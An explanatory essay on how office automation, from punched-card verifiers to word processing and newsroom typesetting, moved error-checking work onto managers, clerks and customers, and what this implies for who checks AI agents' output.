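# How office automation moved checking work onto end users, and what that implies for AI agents

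## What checking work is, and who can be made to do it

For much of the twentieth century, large offices paid people to find other people's errors. Operators keyed punched cards a second time to see whether the first operator had hit the right keys, proofreaders compared pages with manuscripts, and secretaries corrected their managers' letters while typing them. Computers eliminated many of those jobs, including the typing pool. Errors still happened, and usually the person now at the keyboard had to find them or accept them. In the past few years, companies have begun to give whole tasks to AI systems that work through many steps on their own, which again raises the question of who checks the work when a machine does it, now for much larger pieces of work.

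Several of the words for checking work have loose everyday meanings, and the differences between them affect who ends up doing the work.

| Term | Meaning | In an office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | Comparing a piece of work with its source, its purpose or the facts in order to find errors | A clerk reads the totals in a sales report against the invoices. |
| Dedicated checker | A person whose paid job is mainly to find errors in work that others produced | A proofreader reads a brochure that a colleague wrote. |
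| Self-check | A check by the person who produced or commissioned the work | A manager rereads her own memo before sending it. |
| Independent check | A check whose mistakes do not have the same causes as the mistakes in the work | A second clerk adds up the invoices without seeing the first clerk's total. |
| End user | A person who uses a system to do some other job | A doctor types a note into the hospital's record system. |
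| Recipient | The colleague, client or member of the public who has to use the finished work | A finance director sets a budget from the sales report. |
| Sign-off | The act by which a named person accepts responsibility for a piece of work | An engineer puts her name to a drawing before it goes to the builder. |
| Hidden labour | Work that a system needs but that no job description, budget or time record shows | A lawyer spends an evening looking up the cases that a program cited in a draft. |
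| AI agent | An AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing files or records, with little or no instruction in between | A program reads a month of invoices, updates the ledger and emails the late payers. |

A checker can look at whether the work is correct and whether it is the right work. A sales report can match every invoice and still cover the wrong quarter. In its guidance on critical software, NASA asks outside checkers to find out both whether the team built the right system and whether it built the system correctly. NASA also asks for technical, managerial and financial independence, which roughly means that the checkers choose their own methods, answer to different bosses and have a budget that the project cannot cut.

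A second person's check catches more errors, but it can still miss most of them. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, a guide to checking medicines, reports that a single check caught 54% of the cases in which someone had picked up the wrong vial, and a double check caught all of them. For errors in doses that depend on the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The guide recommends that the second person work without knowing the first person's result, because people who check a medicine they prepared themselves tend to see what they expect to see.

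Signing off on work is different from checking it. A manager can sign a report without opening it. The signature then establishes who is responsible for any errors, but it doesn't help find them.

Checking is also easily overlooked. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that people use indicators to judge which work is visible, and that these indicators vary by setting. A timesheet usually has a line for writing a report, but seldom one for reading it and finding nothing wrong. For software, *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) uses "oversight burden" to mean the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating an AI tool's output. It cites practitioners who say this effort sometimes exceeds what the tool saved.

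*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents much as the table does, and adds that they act "with little to no human oversight". On that definition, nobody watches most of the steps, so much of the checking has to be done on the finished work.

### Where the checking can end up

Checking can stay with the person who commissioned the work, pass to the recipient, a paid specialist or another machine, or not be done at all.

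Office workers mostly think that whoever uses AI to do a piece of work should check it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 630 people (63.6%) said that the sender should read and verify the work first. They all work at one technology company, and what people expect of colleagues is weak evidence of what they do themselves. Checking also takes time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared human and agent workflows, found that reviewing and debugging slowed people who used AI to automate their work by 17.7% relative to people who used no AI. People who used AI as an aid, and kept most of their usual way of working, were 24.3% faster.

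If the sender skips the check, the recipient may have to do it. In the Microsoft survey, 187 people (18.9%) complained about this. One of them described polished drafts that nobody had verified, which left the recipient to catch the errors "without the warning that it's needed". Fourteen people objected even to labels asking the reader to verify AI content, and one of them called it subcontracting.

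An employer can instead pay a specialist to check the work, as a hospital does when a second pharmacist recalculates a dose. It is hard to tell how common this is for agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 74% relied on people to validate an agent's output, 52% on a language model acting as judge and 42% on fixed rules, with some using several of these. But the 74% figure covers domain experts, operators and end users alike, so it doesn't show how many of these people had checking as their job and how many had it added to another one.

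Having another machine do the checking is cheap, but the main worry is that the check won't be independent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that an AI auditor with the same assumptions as the agent will have the same blind spots, so it can miss the agent's mistakes. One way round this is to use human judgement to set the machine's limits. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an arrangement in which experts first grade AI answers on pilot tasks. The organisation uses those grades to set the score above which an answer goes out without human review, and a person handles the rest. Simpler rules without this expert calibration, which released an answer whenever the AI checker gave it consistently high scores, either broke the 5% limit on errors or automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

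Work can appear to have been checked when it hasn't been. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed a silent defect. Some had run generic checks that gave no evidence either way, and some had seen evidence of the defect and misread it. This fits what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

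### A 60-minute task

An example with invented numbers shows why a sender might skip the check even without any such bias. A report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With AI, it takes 5 minutes to instruct the system and 15 to check the output. One output in five is wrong, checking catches three quarters of the errors, and a fix takes 20 minutes. The recipient loses 200 minutes to each error that gets through.

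A sender who checks spends 20 minutes instructing and checking. In 15% of cases (0.2 × 0.75) they also spend 20 minutes on a fix, which adds an average of 3 minutes, so they spend 23 minutes in total and save 37. One output in twenty (0.2 × 0.25) still reaches the recipient with an error, and the recipient loses an average of 10 minutes per output. A sender who does not check spends 5 minutes and saves 55, but one output in five then reaches the recipient with an error, and the recipient's average loss rises to 40 minutes.

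| Who checks | Sender saves | Recipient loses | Joint gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sender | 37 | 10 | 27 |
| Nobody | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| The recipient | 55 | 28 | 27 |

By dropping the check the sender gains 18 minutes and the organisation loses 12. (This takes work by hand to be free of errors. If it isn't, AI looks better in every row by the same amount, and the 12 minutes stay.)

In the last row, the recipient does the same 15-minute check and makes the same fixes. The joint gain is again 27 minutes, so passing the check along takes the organisation no extra time, provided that the recipient knows the check is needed and is as good at it as the sender. Both conditions are doubtful, since the recipient did not write the instructions and may not have the sources. The result also depends on there being only one recipient. If three people receive the report and each checks it, the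 joint result is a loss of 29 minutes, against a gain of 7 if the sender checks it once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes the same point about research papers, where the author puts in effort once to structure an argument and every later reader who wants to verify it has to put in effort again.

Skipping the check can also be right. If fewer than about one in nine outputs is wrong, and the other numbers stay the same, checking every output takes more of the organisation's time than it saves. If a missed error loses the organisation 2,000 minutes instead of 200, that threshold falls to about one in a hundred. So whether a falling error rate justifies skipping the check depends on how much time the remaining errors lose.

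In this example, the sender would have a reason to check only if at least 60% of the recipient's loss came back to the sender, for instance through complaints or a manager who counts it. Some of it probably does come back, because people told Choudhuri and colleagues that they trusted a coworker less after receiving careless AI work. But the sender loses that trust only if the recipient notices the carelessness.

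Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a general version of the problem. In their model a worker chooses a probability $d$ of handing the task to AI and an effort $s$ to spend on checking the result. The chance that the task comes out right is

$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_a$ are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance that effort $s$ exposes an AI error. The last term covers the case in which the worker catches the error and redoes the task by hand. The worker weighs success against effort, and the institution assigns its own values to both. Since the worker's payoff is linear in $d$, the best choice is to work entirely by hand, delegate everything and check, or delegate everything without checking. A small difference in checking skill can change which option is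 best for a worker. Delegation can also benefit the worker while harming the institution, even though nobody in the model is biased or misinformed.

In the model, a more capable AI system can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking, because it becomes worth their while to delegate, without checking, tasks they would previously have done themselves. Rewarding checks that the employer can observe helps, though in the 60-minute example the reward would have to be worth at least 18 minutes. The model is still mostly theory. To show how real data could fit it, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 right with AI, and working with AI took about two thirds of the time. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance, and they present the exercise as a demonstration, not a test.

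Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking stays tied to human time, so using unchecked systems becomes "privately rational" and other people bear the risk. That conclusion depends on checking staying expensive, and better automated checkers might make it cheaper.

Software that benefits some people while giving others extra work is much older than AI. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, found this problem in software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). An automatic meeting scheduler helped the manager who called the meeting, but only if subordinates kept electronic calendars they didn't otherwise need. A recorded voice message was quick for the speaker but slow for the listener, who could not skim it. Grudin thought people might tolerate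 this when the speaker outranked the listener, and he considered email an exception because everyone shared the burden about equally. Otherwise he expected such systems to fail because people would not do the extra work. An AI-written report needs less cooperation than a shared calendar because it arrives in the recipient's inbox anyway, so there is less reason to expect such resistance to stop it.

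### Accidental secretaries and accidental managers

Rowland Manthorpe's essay *The case of the disappearing secretary* compares AI with earlier office computers. In 1984 the United States had around 18 million clerical and secretarial workers, about 18% of the workforce. In 2023 it had just under 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants, about 1.1%. These are different categories, and Manthorpe points out that many administrators now have other titles, for example in human resources or compliance. He argues that most of the work spread to everyone else, who now do their own typing and formatting and book their own travel. "Computerisation turned everyone into an accidental secretary," he writes, and AI "will turn everyone into an accidental manager", with supervising agents becoming one more chore on top of the job.

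But Manthorpe's essay also suggests that although computers broke up the secretary's job, the next era "may rebundle it back into AI". Manthorpe gives the example of detailed minutes, which became less common once managers no longer had secretaries to take them and which AI transcription is now bringing back. Office workers could therefore do less of the typing and booking themselves but have to supervise the AI that does it.

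The essay has little evidence about checking in particular. It draws on employment counts, reports from the period and the memories of the writer's mother, a former secretary. These are decent evidence that typing moved to managers, but they don't establish that checking moved with it or that more errors got through afterwards. Checking an agent's memo could also be harder or easier than checking one's own. A manager who typed her own memo in 1985 at least knew what she had meant to say, whereas a manager who gets a memo from an agent has to read it to find out what it says. But she can have a second agent check it for very little money.

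## From paid card verifiers to data entry at the source, 1949 to 1985

From the 1950s into the 1970s, offices used punched cards to enter much of their data into machines. Each card had 80 columns, and the holes in each column stood for one letter, digit or symbol. Operators read order forms, time cards or cheques and used a keyboard machine to punch the contents into cards. Where a mistake could be expensive, the office paid a second operator to key every card again.

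### Keying every card twice

IBM's machine for this second keying was the 056 verifier, which came out in 1949 alongside two card punches. Columbia University Computing History's *IBM Key Punches* lists a successor in 1964. The verifier looked much like a punch. Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 026 Key Punch*, which places these machines in banks and the military, describes the procedure:

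1. One operator reads the source document and punches the card.
2. A second operator loads the punched card into the verifier and keys the same data from the same document.
3. The verifier compares each keystroke with the holes already in the card. If a column doesn't match, the machine cuts a notch in the card's top edge above it.
4. If every column matches, the machine cuts a notch in the right-hand edge, which marks the card as good.

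The second operator only has to type, and the machine makes the comparison, so the operator doesn't have to spot differences between two texts as a proofreader does. The operator also works from the document rather than from the first operator's result, which is what ECRI recommends for double-checking medicines.

Some invented figures show how well this can work. Suppose a job has 10,000 fields (a field is one item on a card, such as a price or a customer number) and the first operator gets 1% of them wrong. That makes 100 wrong fields. The second operator also errs 1% of the time, so in about 99 of the 100 they key the right value and the verifier flags the difference. In the remaining one both operators have erred, but the error survives only if they hit the same wrong key. If that happens one time in ten, the number of surviving errors is

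$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

or one error in every ten jobs of this size. The verifier also flags about 99 fields that were right all along, because the second operator slips on 1% of the 9,900 good ones. So about half the flags are false alarms, and somebody has to go back to the document to settle each one.

An error rate of 1% is plausible. IBM's *Data Entry Marketing Guide*, a confidential 1969 manual for its sales staff, estimates that operators catch about five in six of their own keying errors, and a simulation in its appendix assumes one caught error every 266 characters. Together, these figures imply roughly one uncaught error every 1,330 characters, or an error in about 1% of fields if each field has 13 characters.

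The calculation assumes that the two operators' mistakes are unrelated. This is mostly true of slips of the finger, but often not of misreadings. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 fields contain a handwritten 1 that looks like a 7, and both operators read it as a 7 in ten of them. All ten cards get their notch, so these few badly written digits let through 100 times as many errors as all the slips of the finger. A second operator can catch errors caused by the first one's bad habits, but not those caused by a document that misleads them both. Rekeying independently checks the first operator's typing, but it doesn't check the document itself. If a salesman writes down the wrong price, both operators key what he wrote and the error goes undetected.

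Offices also checked paperwork with control totals, which Van Ness (1962) describes in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing*. Before sending a batch of time cards for punching, someone added up the hours on an adding machine and attached the tape. The hours on the punched cards then had to add up to the same total. This caught a lost card or a mistyped number of hours, but not two errors that cancelled out or hours credited to the wrong person. Van Ness also warned that the machines processed wrong data as fast as right data and missed mistakes that any clerk would see, so reports could be no more accurate than the documents behind them. He left control of those documents with the department that sent them. The verifiers companies paid were therefore mostly checking copying, and whoever filled in the form was already responsible for whether it was true.

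Rekeying also takes the same time however few errors there are. The National Bureau of Standards' *Selection of Data Entry Equipment* (1979), a guide for US federal agencies, gives 7,500 keystrokes an hour as a realistic sustained speed for keypunching. At that speed, rekeying 10,000 fields of 13 characters takes about 17 hours, which is about ten minutes per error if there are 100 errors and nearly two hours per error if there are ten. Van Ness recalled a time when labour was cheap and it "was not costly to check and doublecheck data". Average hourly earnings rose from 63 cents in 1939 to $2.35 in 1960, before allowing for inflation, and he thought the old approach had become less practical.

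### IBM's case for entering data where it arises

The 1969 guide prices a sales-order job with 70,000 invoices a week. The customer has 17 card punches, 12 verifiers and 29 operators, and the operation costs $15,313 (evidently per month, since each operator costs $450). If one operator works each machine, the verifiers and their operators cost about $6,100, or 40% of the total. Verifiers are there to find copying errors, so this expense gives the company a strong reason to stop copying the data.

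In a sales guide, IBM advised its staff to look for systems with as few recording steps as possible, because "The most accurate data is available at the first stage of recording." IBM claimed that a customer who could put a printer terminal where the document was created would eliminate the cost of the keypunch, the verifier and their operators. The reasoning is that a verifier checks copying, so there is nothing to verify if the first record is already machine-readable. A chart of one application shows about 20 steps for punched cards and three for a terminal at the origin of the transaction, none of them verification.

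This is right about copying errors, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the original record. A clerk who mistypes an order as it comes in leaves no earlier document to compare it with. According to the guide, the person recording the transaction will check it by eye, which saves even more than replacing rekeying with proofreading. A self-check then replaces a check by a second person. It could still be the better check, because the person who took the order knows what the customer wanted and a keypunch operator doesn't. The estimate that operators catch five in six of their own errors also supports self-checking, but it comes from people who keyed all day and might not hold for a sales clerk who types occasionally.

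The guide says little about how much time this takes the people at the source. Its most direct remark concerns optical readers, which read printed or hand-printed characters from a form. If many people each fill in a small quantity a day, it advises, "the individual additional time will not be noticeable", so the designer can concentrate on cheaper printing devices and a faster system. For people who prepare documents full time, it recommends designing the work around their speed and accuracy. The remark is about forms, not terminals, and IBM offers no measurements to support it. People may well not notice the extra time, but 500 people each spending two more minutes a day would together spend nearly 17 hours, equivalent to about two full-time jobs, and no department's budget would show it.

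The costing of the order job has the same gap. An optical reader cuts the total from $15,313 with punched cards to $10,544, a saving of nearly a third, but only if the people who write the orders print their digits clearly enough for the machine. IBM calls "control" over these people the key to justifying the purchase. The $10,544 covers equipment, forms, the remaining operators and part of a programmer's time, but not the extra time people spend filling in the forms carefully. They were already writing the orders by hand, so that extra time may have been small. If they can't print clearly enough and the company has to hire typists to copy out the orders for the reader, the total rises to $16,506, which is more than with punched cards.

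The case for change was nonetheless good. One of the guide's examples is a magazine publisher with errors in 15% of its transactions. Causes included keying mistakes, misspelled cities, wrong addresses and entries that didn't match the subscriber file. About 80% of the publisher's input costs came from finding the original document, correcting the entry, putting it into a new batch and running it again. With display terminals connected to the computer, errors would no longer have to go through this process. IBM estimated that the terminals would cut the cost of the job by 20%, even with the publisher paying IBM 40% more in rent. More rekeying would not have achieved this saving, since it can't find an address that was already wrong on the paper.

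The guide also describes a drug wholesaler that justified terminals by the extra sales it expected. Its staff would confirm telephone orders immediately and suggest substitutes for out-of-stock items. Customers would benefit too, and could correct a mistake before the goods left the warehouse.

These estimates come from IBM, which sold the equipment. By its own figures, equipment made up only 10–15% of the cost of a keypunch installation and staff made up most of the rest, so IBM could earn much more if customers spent money on machines instead of wages. The examples also differ in who does the work. Paid data-entry operators could have used all of the publisher's terminals, in which case none of the checking would have moved to end users. Only terminals and machine-readable forms at the point of origin moved checking to end users.

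### What automatic checks catch

Programs took over part of the verifiers' work through edit checks, which automatically test entered data, for instance its format or total. In IBM's plan to run the order job on display terminals, 22 operators do the work of 29, partly because the program tests customer and invoice numbers and multiplies quantity by price. The total cost falls by only about 3%, because the equipment costs nearly three times as much as before.

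The National Bureau of Standards describes six kinds of edit check. The examples in this table are invented.

| Edit check | What the program does | An error it catches | An error it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Looks for empty fields, and for letters where digits belong | A letter O typed for a zero | 40 typed for 50 |
| Range | Compares a value with set limits | 400 hours on a weekly time card | 39 hours typed for 36 |
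| Check digit | Recalculates an extra digit at the end of a number | Two swapped digits in an account number | Another customer's valid account number |
| Zero balancing | Compares totals before and after entry | One mistyped payment in a batch | Two mistyped payments that cancel out |
| Logical | Compares one field with another | A delivery date before the order date | A delivery date a week too late |
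| Table lookup | Looks for the entry in a stored list | A product code that doesn't exist | A valid code for the wrong product |

Check digits are the cleverest of these. Take the account number 4271 and a common type of formula known as modulus 11. Multiply the digits by 5, 4, 3 and 2 and add up the results:

$$4\times5 + 2\times4 + 7\times3 + 1\times2 = 51$$

The check digit is whatever brings this sum to a multiple of 11, here 4, so the full account number is 42714. If an operator swaps the 7 and the 1 and types 42174, the sum is 45. Adding the check digit makes 49, which is not a multiple of 11, so the program rejects the number. This formula catches any one wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, but it doesn't catch a valid number copied from the wrong line of the customer list.

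None of the six reliably catches a plausible wrong value, such as an order for 12 cases when the customer wanted 21. An edit check can only compare an entry with a rule, a list, a total, another field or something else the computer has. A rule that adds up an AI agent's invoices has the same limit. On a paper order that gives quantity, price and amount, a mistyped quantity shows up because quantity times price no longer equals the amount. If a clerk types the quantity straight into a terminal and the program calculates the amount, the two will agree even when the quantity is wrong. So entering data at the source removes a copying step, but it can also remove the duplicate information that would have exposed a mistake. Someone then has to ask the customer or read the order back to find it.

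### When a second keying was worth paying for

An error costs more the later someone finds it. The National Bureau of Standards gives estimates of about 10 cents to correct a wrong character at entry, and $2 or more once it has reached the stored file or the processing stage. Error handling could account for more than 30% of a data-entry system's total cost, counting both the staff time spent tracing and correcting errors and the work the system didn't get through meanwhile. The bureau doesn't explain where the estimates come from and notes that the $2 figure depends on the installation, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

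Correcting an error late costs twenty times as much as correcting it at entry, which is a strong reason to check early but doesn't show who should do the checking. In the example of 10,000 fields, with one wrong character in each wrong field, correcting 100 errors at entry instead of later saves about $190. Rekeying takes 17 hours, so it saves about $11 an hour, far more than the roughly $2.60 an hour that IBM's $450-a-month operators cost in 1969. But if edit checks have already removed 90 of the 100 errors, rekeying saves only about $1.10 an hour, which is less than it costs.

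This is a good reason for companies to have dropped verifiers, and it holds even if they didn't push the work onto anyone else. Cheap automatic checks removed the easy errors and left too few to justify an expensive check. But most of the remaining errors would have been plausible values, which rekeying is good at catching when the mistake is in the typing. An average of about $2 is also a poor guide for a field such as the amount of a payment, where one wrong digit can cost thousands.

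The equipment changed gradually. The National Bureau of Standards calculated that three machines recording on magnetic tape could replace five card punches and verifiers, partly because the same machine could both enter and verify data. Even offices that still paid people to rekey data no longer needed separate verifying machines. The bureau also supported moving data entry closer to the source. It considered keypunching prone to undiscovered errors, partly because operators generally sat far from the data's source and presumably could not easily ask about an odd entry.

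### Data entry passes to professionals and customers

By the mid-1980s, employment figures showed the decline in paid keying. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for the US Congress, lists keypunching among ten occupations that shrank between 1970 and 1978. It also cites a government projection that the number of data-entry operators would fall by about 11% between 1982 and 1995, while total employment grew by about 25%. According to the study, keying the same data a second time might eventually disappear almost completely.

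It describes several ways to eliminate data-entry work. Computers can send data directly to each other, and scanners can read it from paper. An organisation can also "allow (or require)" its customers to enter the data, as a bank does when a customer uses a cash machine or pays a bill from a home computer. Nobody has to retype a bill that two computers exchange, but at a cash machine the customer still types, and the bank no longer pays for that work. The customer is well placed to catch mistakes, being the only person who can tell that $200 should have been $20, but there is no second person to catch a mistake the customer misses.

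Professionals took on keyboard work too, and many of them wanted it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which calls this the "clericalization of professional work", says it appealed to them because they could control the pace and quality of their own documents, revise as they went and stop queuing for a typist. In many offices one secretary now served three to five professionals instead of one boss. Grudin's meeting scheduler gave subordinates extra work for their manager's benefit, but these professionals benefited from their own extra work, which may be why so few resisted.

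Some work moved the other way, from professionals to clerks. At a New York City agency, professional caseworkers had sorted letters from clients and typed one of four standard replies. After automation, lower-paid clerks called up the client's file and pressed a key to send the right one.

The study also has a good argument that dividing work among many people makes errors harder to correct. At one bank, issuing an international letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a foreign seller) took 14 workers 23 steps over three days. In offices organised like this, usually no single employee had all the information needed to correct a mistake, so papers could circulate several times. The bank later gave each worker a terminal and had them handle every step for a set of customers. Each customer then had one person to call, who could see the whole transaction. There are no error counts from before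 and after the change, so the case shows why this might reduce mistakes but not by how much.

But seeing the whole transaction on a screen is different from having done the steps. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that people have difficulty detecting and correcting errors when computers take over judgements. In banks, accountants who had once made the entries now investigated anomalies that the computer listed, and new kinds of error and fraud appeared. One bank manager complained that new staff, though more technical, "have an inferior understanding of the banking business" because they had never seen the manual procedures. These staff would have to recognise wrong entries that the computer did not list.

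## Typing and proofreading pass to managers and reporters, 1970 to 2000

While companies were moving data entry out to sales clerks and customers, many were trying to centralise typing. Around 1970, IBM and American office-management magazines began to promote "word processing", which then meant a way of organising typists. Managers would give up their personal secretaries and dictate into a recording machine or over the telephone, and specialists in a central pool would type from the recordings all day. Walter Kleinschrod, who edited one of the magazines, cited findings that a secretary might spend only 2% of her time taking dictation and 19% typing and proofreading. He thought a well-supervised centre could speed up the work by 500 to 1,000%.

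The price of the machines was another reason to centralise. IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter cost $7,875 in 1972, a lot for something a secretary would use for a fifth of the day. Its operator corrected a slip by backspacing and typing over it, which made a mess on the paper but left the right text on the tape. The machine then typed out a clean copy at about 175 words a minute. The tape also reduced proofreading. On an ordinary typewriter, changing a paragraph often meant retyping the whole page, and someone had to proofread all of it again because the typist could make new mistakes in lines that had been right. The tape reproduced the unchanged lines exactly, so only the new ones needed checking.

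### What a secretary checked before the manager signed

A secretary who took dictation also checked the letter. She turned her shorthand into sentences, worked out the spelling and punctuation, looked up the address, and read the typed page against her notes. The manager then read the letter and signed it. The two were likely to miss different things. Because the secretary hadn't composed the letter, she could notice a sentence that made no sense. The manager could catch mistakes she had missed, since he was reading a page he hadn't typed.

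Some of a secretary's checks had little to do with typing. If a manager dictated an invitation for Thursday the 14th, a secretary who kept his diary would see that the 14th was a Friday and that he would be in Chicago. An operator in a word processing centre could compare the letter with the recording, but the recording had the same wrong date. Centres therefore kept the check on copying, much as card verifiers did, and gave up most of the checks that depended on knowing the manager's business.

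The operators also had complaints. In 1972 an operator who signed herself D.W. wrote to a trade magazine that she had the lowest pay in the office and spent the day facing a wall among noisy machines. The job needed people who typed well, could spell and didn't get bored, and she found such people rare. Two thirds of the operators in her office had left in the past year. She also predicted that easy corrections would lead to endless rewriting.

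Centres coped badly with complex or unusual documents. One organisation removed every typewriter from its floors over a weekend to make staff use the new centre. By 1975 an IBM vice-president had admitted that the company had pushed centres on firms they might not suit. Centres remained the norm into the 1980s mainly because a word processing workstation still cost $10,000 or more, which was hard to justify for one secretary.

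Computer companies had meanwhile begun to argue that every manager should have a screen, presumably because a productivity gain is worth more when the employee is highly paid. Managers were better placed than typists to refuse, and few companies bought the systems. Xerox's 1981 workstation cost $16,595 without a printer. The personal computer succeeded because it was cheap. By the mid-1980s it could do most of what a dedicated word processor did, and typing moved from the centres back to department secretaries and, increasingly, to managers and professionals.

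A manager who types her own letter may be the only person to read it before it goes out. No typist can mishear her, so she doesn't have to check a typist's version against what she said. But if she misremembers a date, she will type the wrong one. It will look right to her when she proofreads the letter, and a spelling checker won't flag it.

### What it cost to do without support staff

In 1985 Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, began studying what front-office computers were worth to the companies that bought them. He published the results in 1992, and the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport describes them in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. In twenty case studies of departments in five large US corporations, Sassone measured how much work people did and what skill level it required. He found that managers and professionals spent a surprising amount of time on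 tasks that lower-paid staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior staff spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations. At a large bank, corporate bankers spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

According to Newport, computers were a major cause because they let managers do administrative tasks themselves, and companies then found they needed fewer support staff. Sassone compared a typical department with one where people kept more closely to work at their own level. He estimated that the typical office could save over 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer managers and professionals and more support staff.

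This is an estimate of what offices could have saved, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which some of them rehired their secretaries. The saving also depends on employing fewer managers. A company that hired the secretaries and kept all its managers would have a larger payroll, and any gain would have to come from what the managers did with their extra time. Some of the low-skill work may have been worth senior people's time, since a banker who takes a routine call may learn that the client is in trouble. Newport also has a stake in the argument, since he has written a book in favour of long stretches of concentrated work.

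The evidence about checking is indirect. Sassone sorted work by the skill it needed and had no category for checking, so his figures can't show how much of the extra work was finding errors. They also can't show whether the marketing staff's charts had more mistakes than an assistant's would have had. The staff's charts might have had fewer, because the person who made the chart knew what the numbers ought to look like. The study supports a more general claim, that work can move to better-paid people without anyone deciding that they should do it.

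If Sassone's estimate is even roughly right, companies lost money by cutting support staff but kept doing it. An example with invented numbers shows how the loss could look like a saving. Ten professionals cost $70,000 each and share a secretary who costs $30,000. The company gives them computers and cuts the secretary's job, and each professional then spends two hours of a 40-hour week on the typing, filing and booking the secretary used to do. That is 5% of their time, worth $3,500 a year per person, or $35,000 for all ten. The company is $5,000 a year worse off, before paying for the computers. But its accounts show $30,000 less in salaries and don't record the 20 hours a week of lost time, because the professionals' pay hasn't changed.

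With these numbers, the company breaks even if the extra work takes each professional about 1.7 hours a week, or 17 hours in total for work that took the secretary 40. It's easy to believe the extra work would be that small for letters, because a professional who composes at the keyboard doesn't dictate or write the text out by hand first, and doesn't need to read over a typist's version. It's harder to believe for filing or booking a flight, where the professional goes through the same steps as the secretary with less practice. So a company could save money by having professionals do their own typing but lose money by having them take over the rest of the secretary's job.

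The hidden labour may also come out of the professionals' free time. If they do the extra two hours in the evening, the company gets the same work as before for $30,000 less. Under Sassone's method, those hours would presumably still count as senior time spent on junior work, but cutting the job would have been profitable for the employer.

The decline in secretarial work that Manthorpe describes took decades. Sales of electronic typewriters were still growing in 1988. In the mid-2000s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was projecting further falls in specialised data-entry and word-processing jobs, as more data arrived electronically or customers typed it in themselves. Some of the lost work was like D.W.'s, which few people would want back. The spread of keyboards also undermined the common assumption that typing was low-status work suitable only for women.

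### When the reporter's keystrokes set the type

In newspapers, checking for copying errors was a separate job, so it is easier to see why it disappeared. Until the 1970s, a reporter typed a story, editors corrected it, and a typesetter retyped it on a Linotype, a machine that cast each line in metal. A proofreader compared a print of the type with the edited manuscript and marked the differences for the Linotype operator to correct. *Where have they gone?* (Seares, 2014) describes this routine at Philippine newspapers, and it was much the same in the United States.

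Locke's *Telecommunication in the News Industry* reports that retyping stories at the *Los Angeles Times* introduced errors that cost thousands of dollars in proofreading and corrections. Editors also spent hours waiting for corrected type. Earlier machines had made retyping faster, but in 1974 the newspaper began to plan a system that would eliminate it. The system would "save the original key stroke" by sending the text the reporter typed and the editor corrected straight to the typesetting machine. Fleischman (1977), in *The L.A. Times*, compares this to frying eggs directly on the plate.

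Some of the typesetter's knowledge went into the software. Herb Mann, a former composing-room foreman, spent his last years at the newspaper writing layouts for items such as the daily weather table, so that a news clerk would only have to type in the temperatures. Responsibility for the rest went to the newsroom. A systems analyst told Fleischman that the news staff would now do everything the production department had done for them.

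The change took longer than its planners expected. By the end of 1974 the newspaper had stopped using metal type, but typists still retyped the edited stories in a typeface that a scanner could read. Fleischman's second instalment of *The L.A. Times* (1977) describes what happened to the staff. Linotype operators with 22 or more years' service became proofreaders, under a policy that no permanent employee would lose a job to automation. The newspaper let go many part-time operators, some after eight years there. It hired the typists, most of them women, on the understanding that it would eventually lay them off. After abandoning its first attempt at a newsroom system, the newspaper bought a different one in 1981.

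Once reporters' own keystrokes set the type, proofreaders had no second version to compare with the first. The table shows how this affected different kinds of error.

| Error | When a typesetter retyped the story | When the reporter's text set the type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The typesetter hits a wrong key | The proofreader finds it by comparing the proof with the manuscript | It can't happen |
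| The typesetter skips a line | The proofreader finds it in the same way | It can't happen |
| The reporter misspells a name | An editor, the typesetter or the proofreader may notice | An editor may notice |
| The reporter gives two different ages for the same person | An editor, the typesetter or the proofreader may notice | An editor may notice |
| The reporter writes down a plausible wrong figure | Nobody can tell from the text | Nobody can tell from the text |

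In the third and fourth rows, the people who retyped text also checked it, though this was nobody's official job. *Lynton Appleberry Linotypist* (Fleischman, 1978) profiles the man who set the type for Fleischman's college newspaper in Ohio. Appleberry fixed spelling and grammar and cut garbled phrases. When Fleischman, then the editor, wrote long articles about the college's finances, Appleberry inserted notes in the proofs that gave the history Fleischman had left out. Fleischman deleted them at first, but later worked them into his articles without credit. Appleberry said he caught so much because typesetters go over text letter by letter. The newspaper then leased an IBM machine, and a student typed the finished copy in the editor's office.

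It's hard to know how many typesetters read this carefully. Their usual instruction was to follow the copy "even if it flies out the window". The newspaper didn't obviously suffer from losing Appleberry. He thought it looked worse, but that the writing was, if anything, better.

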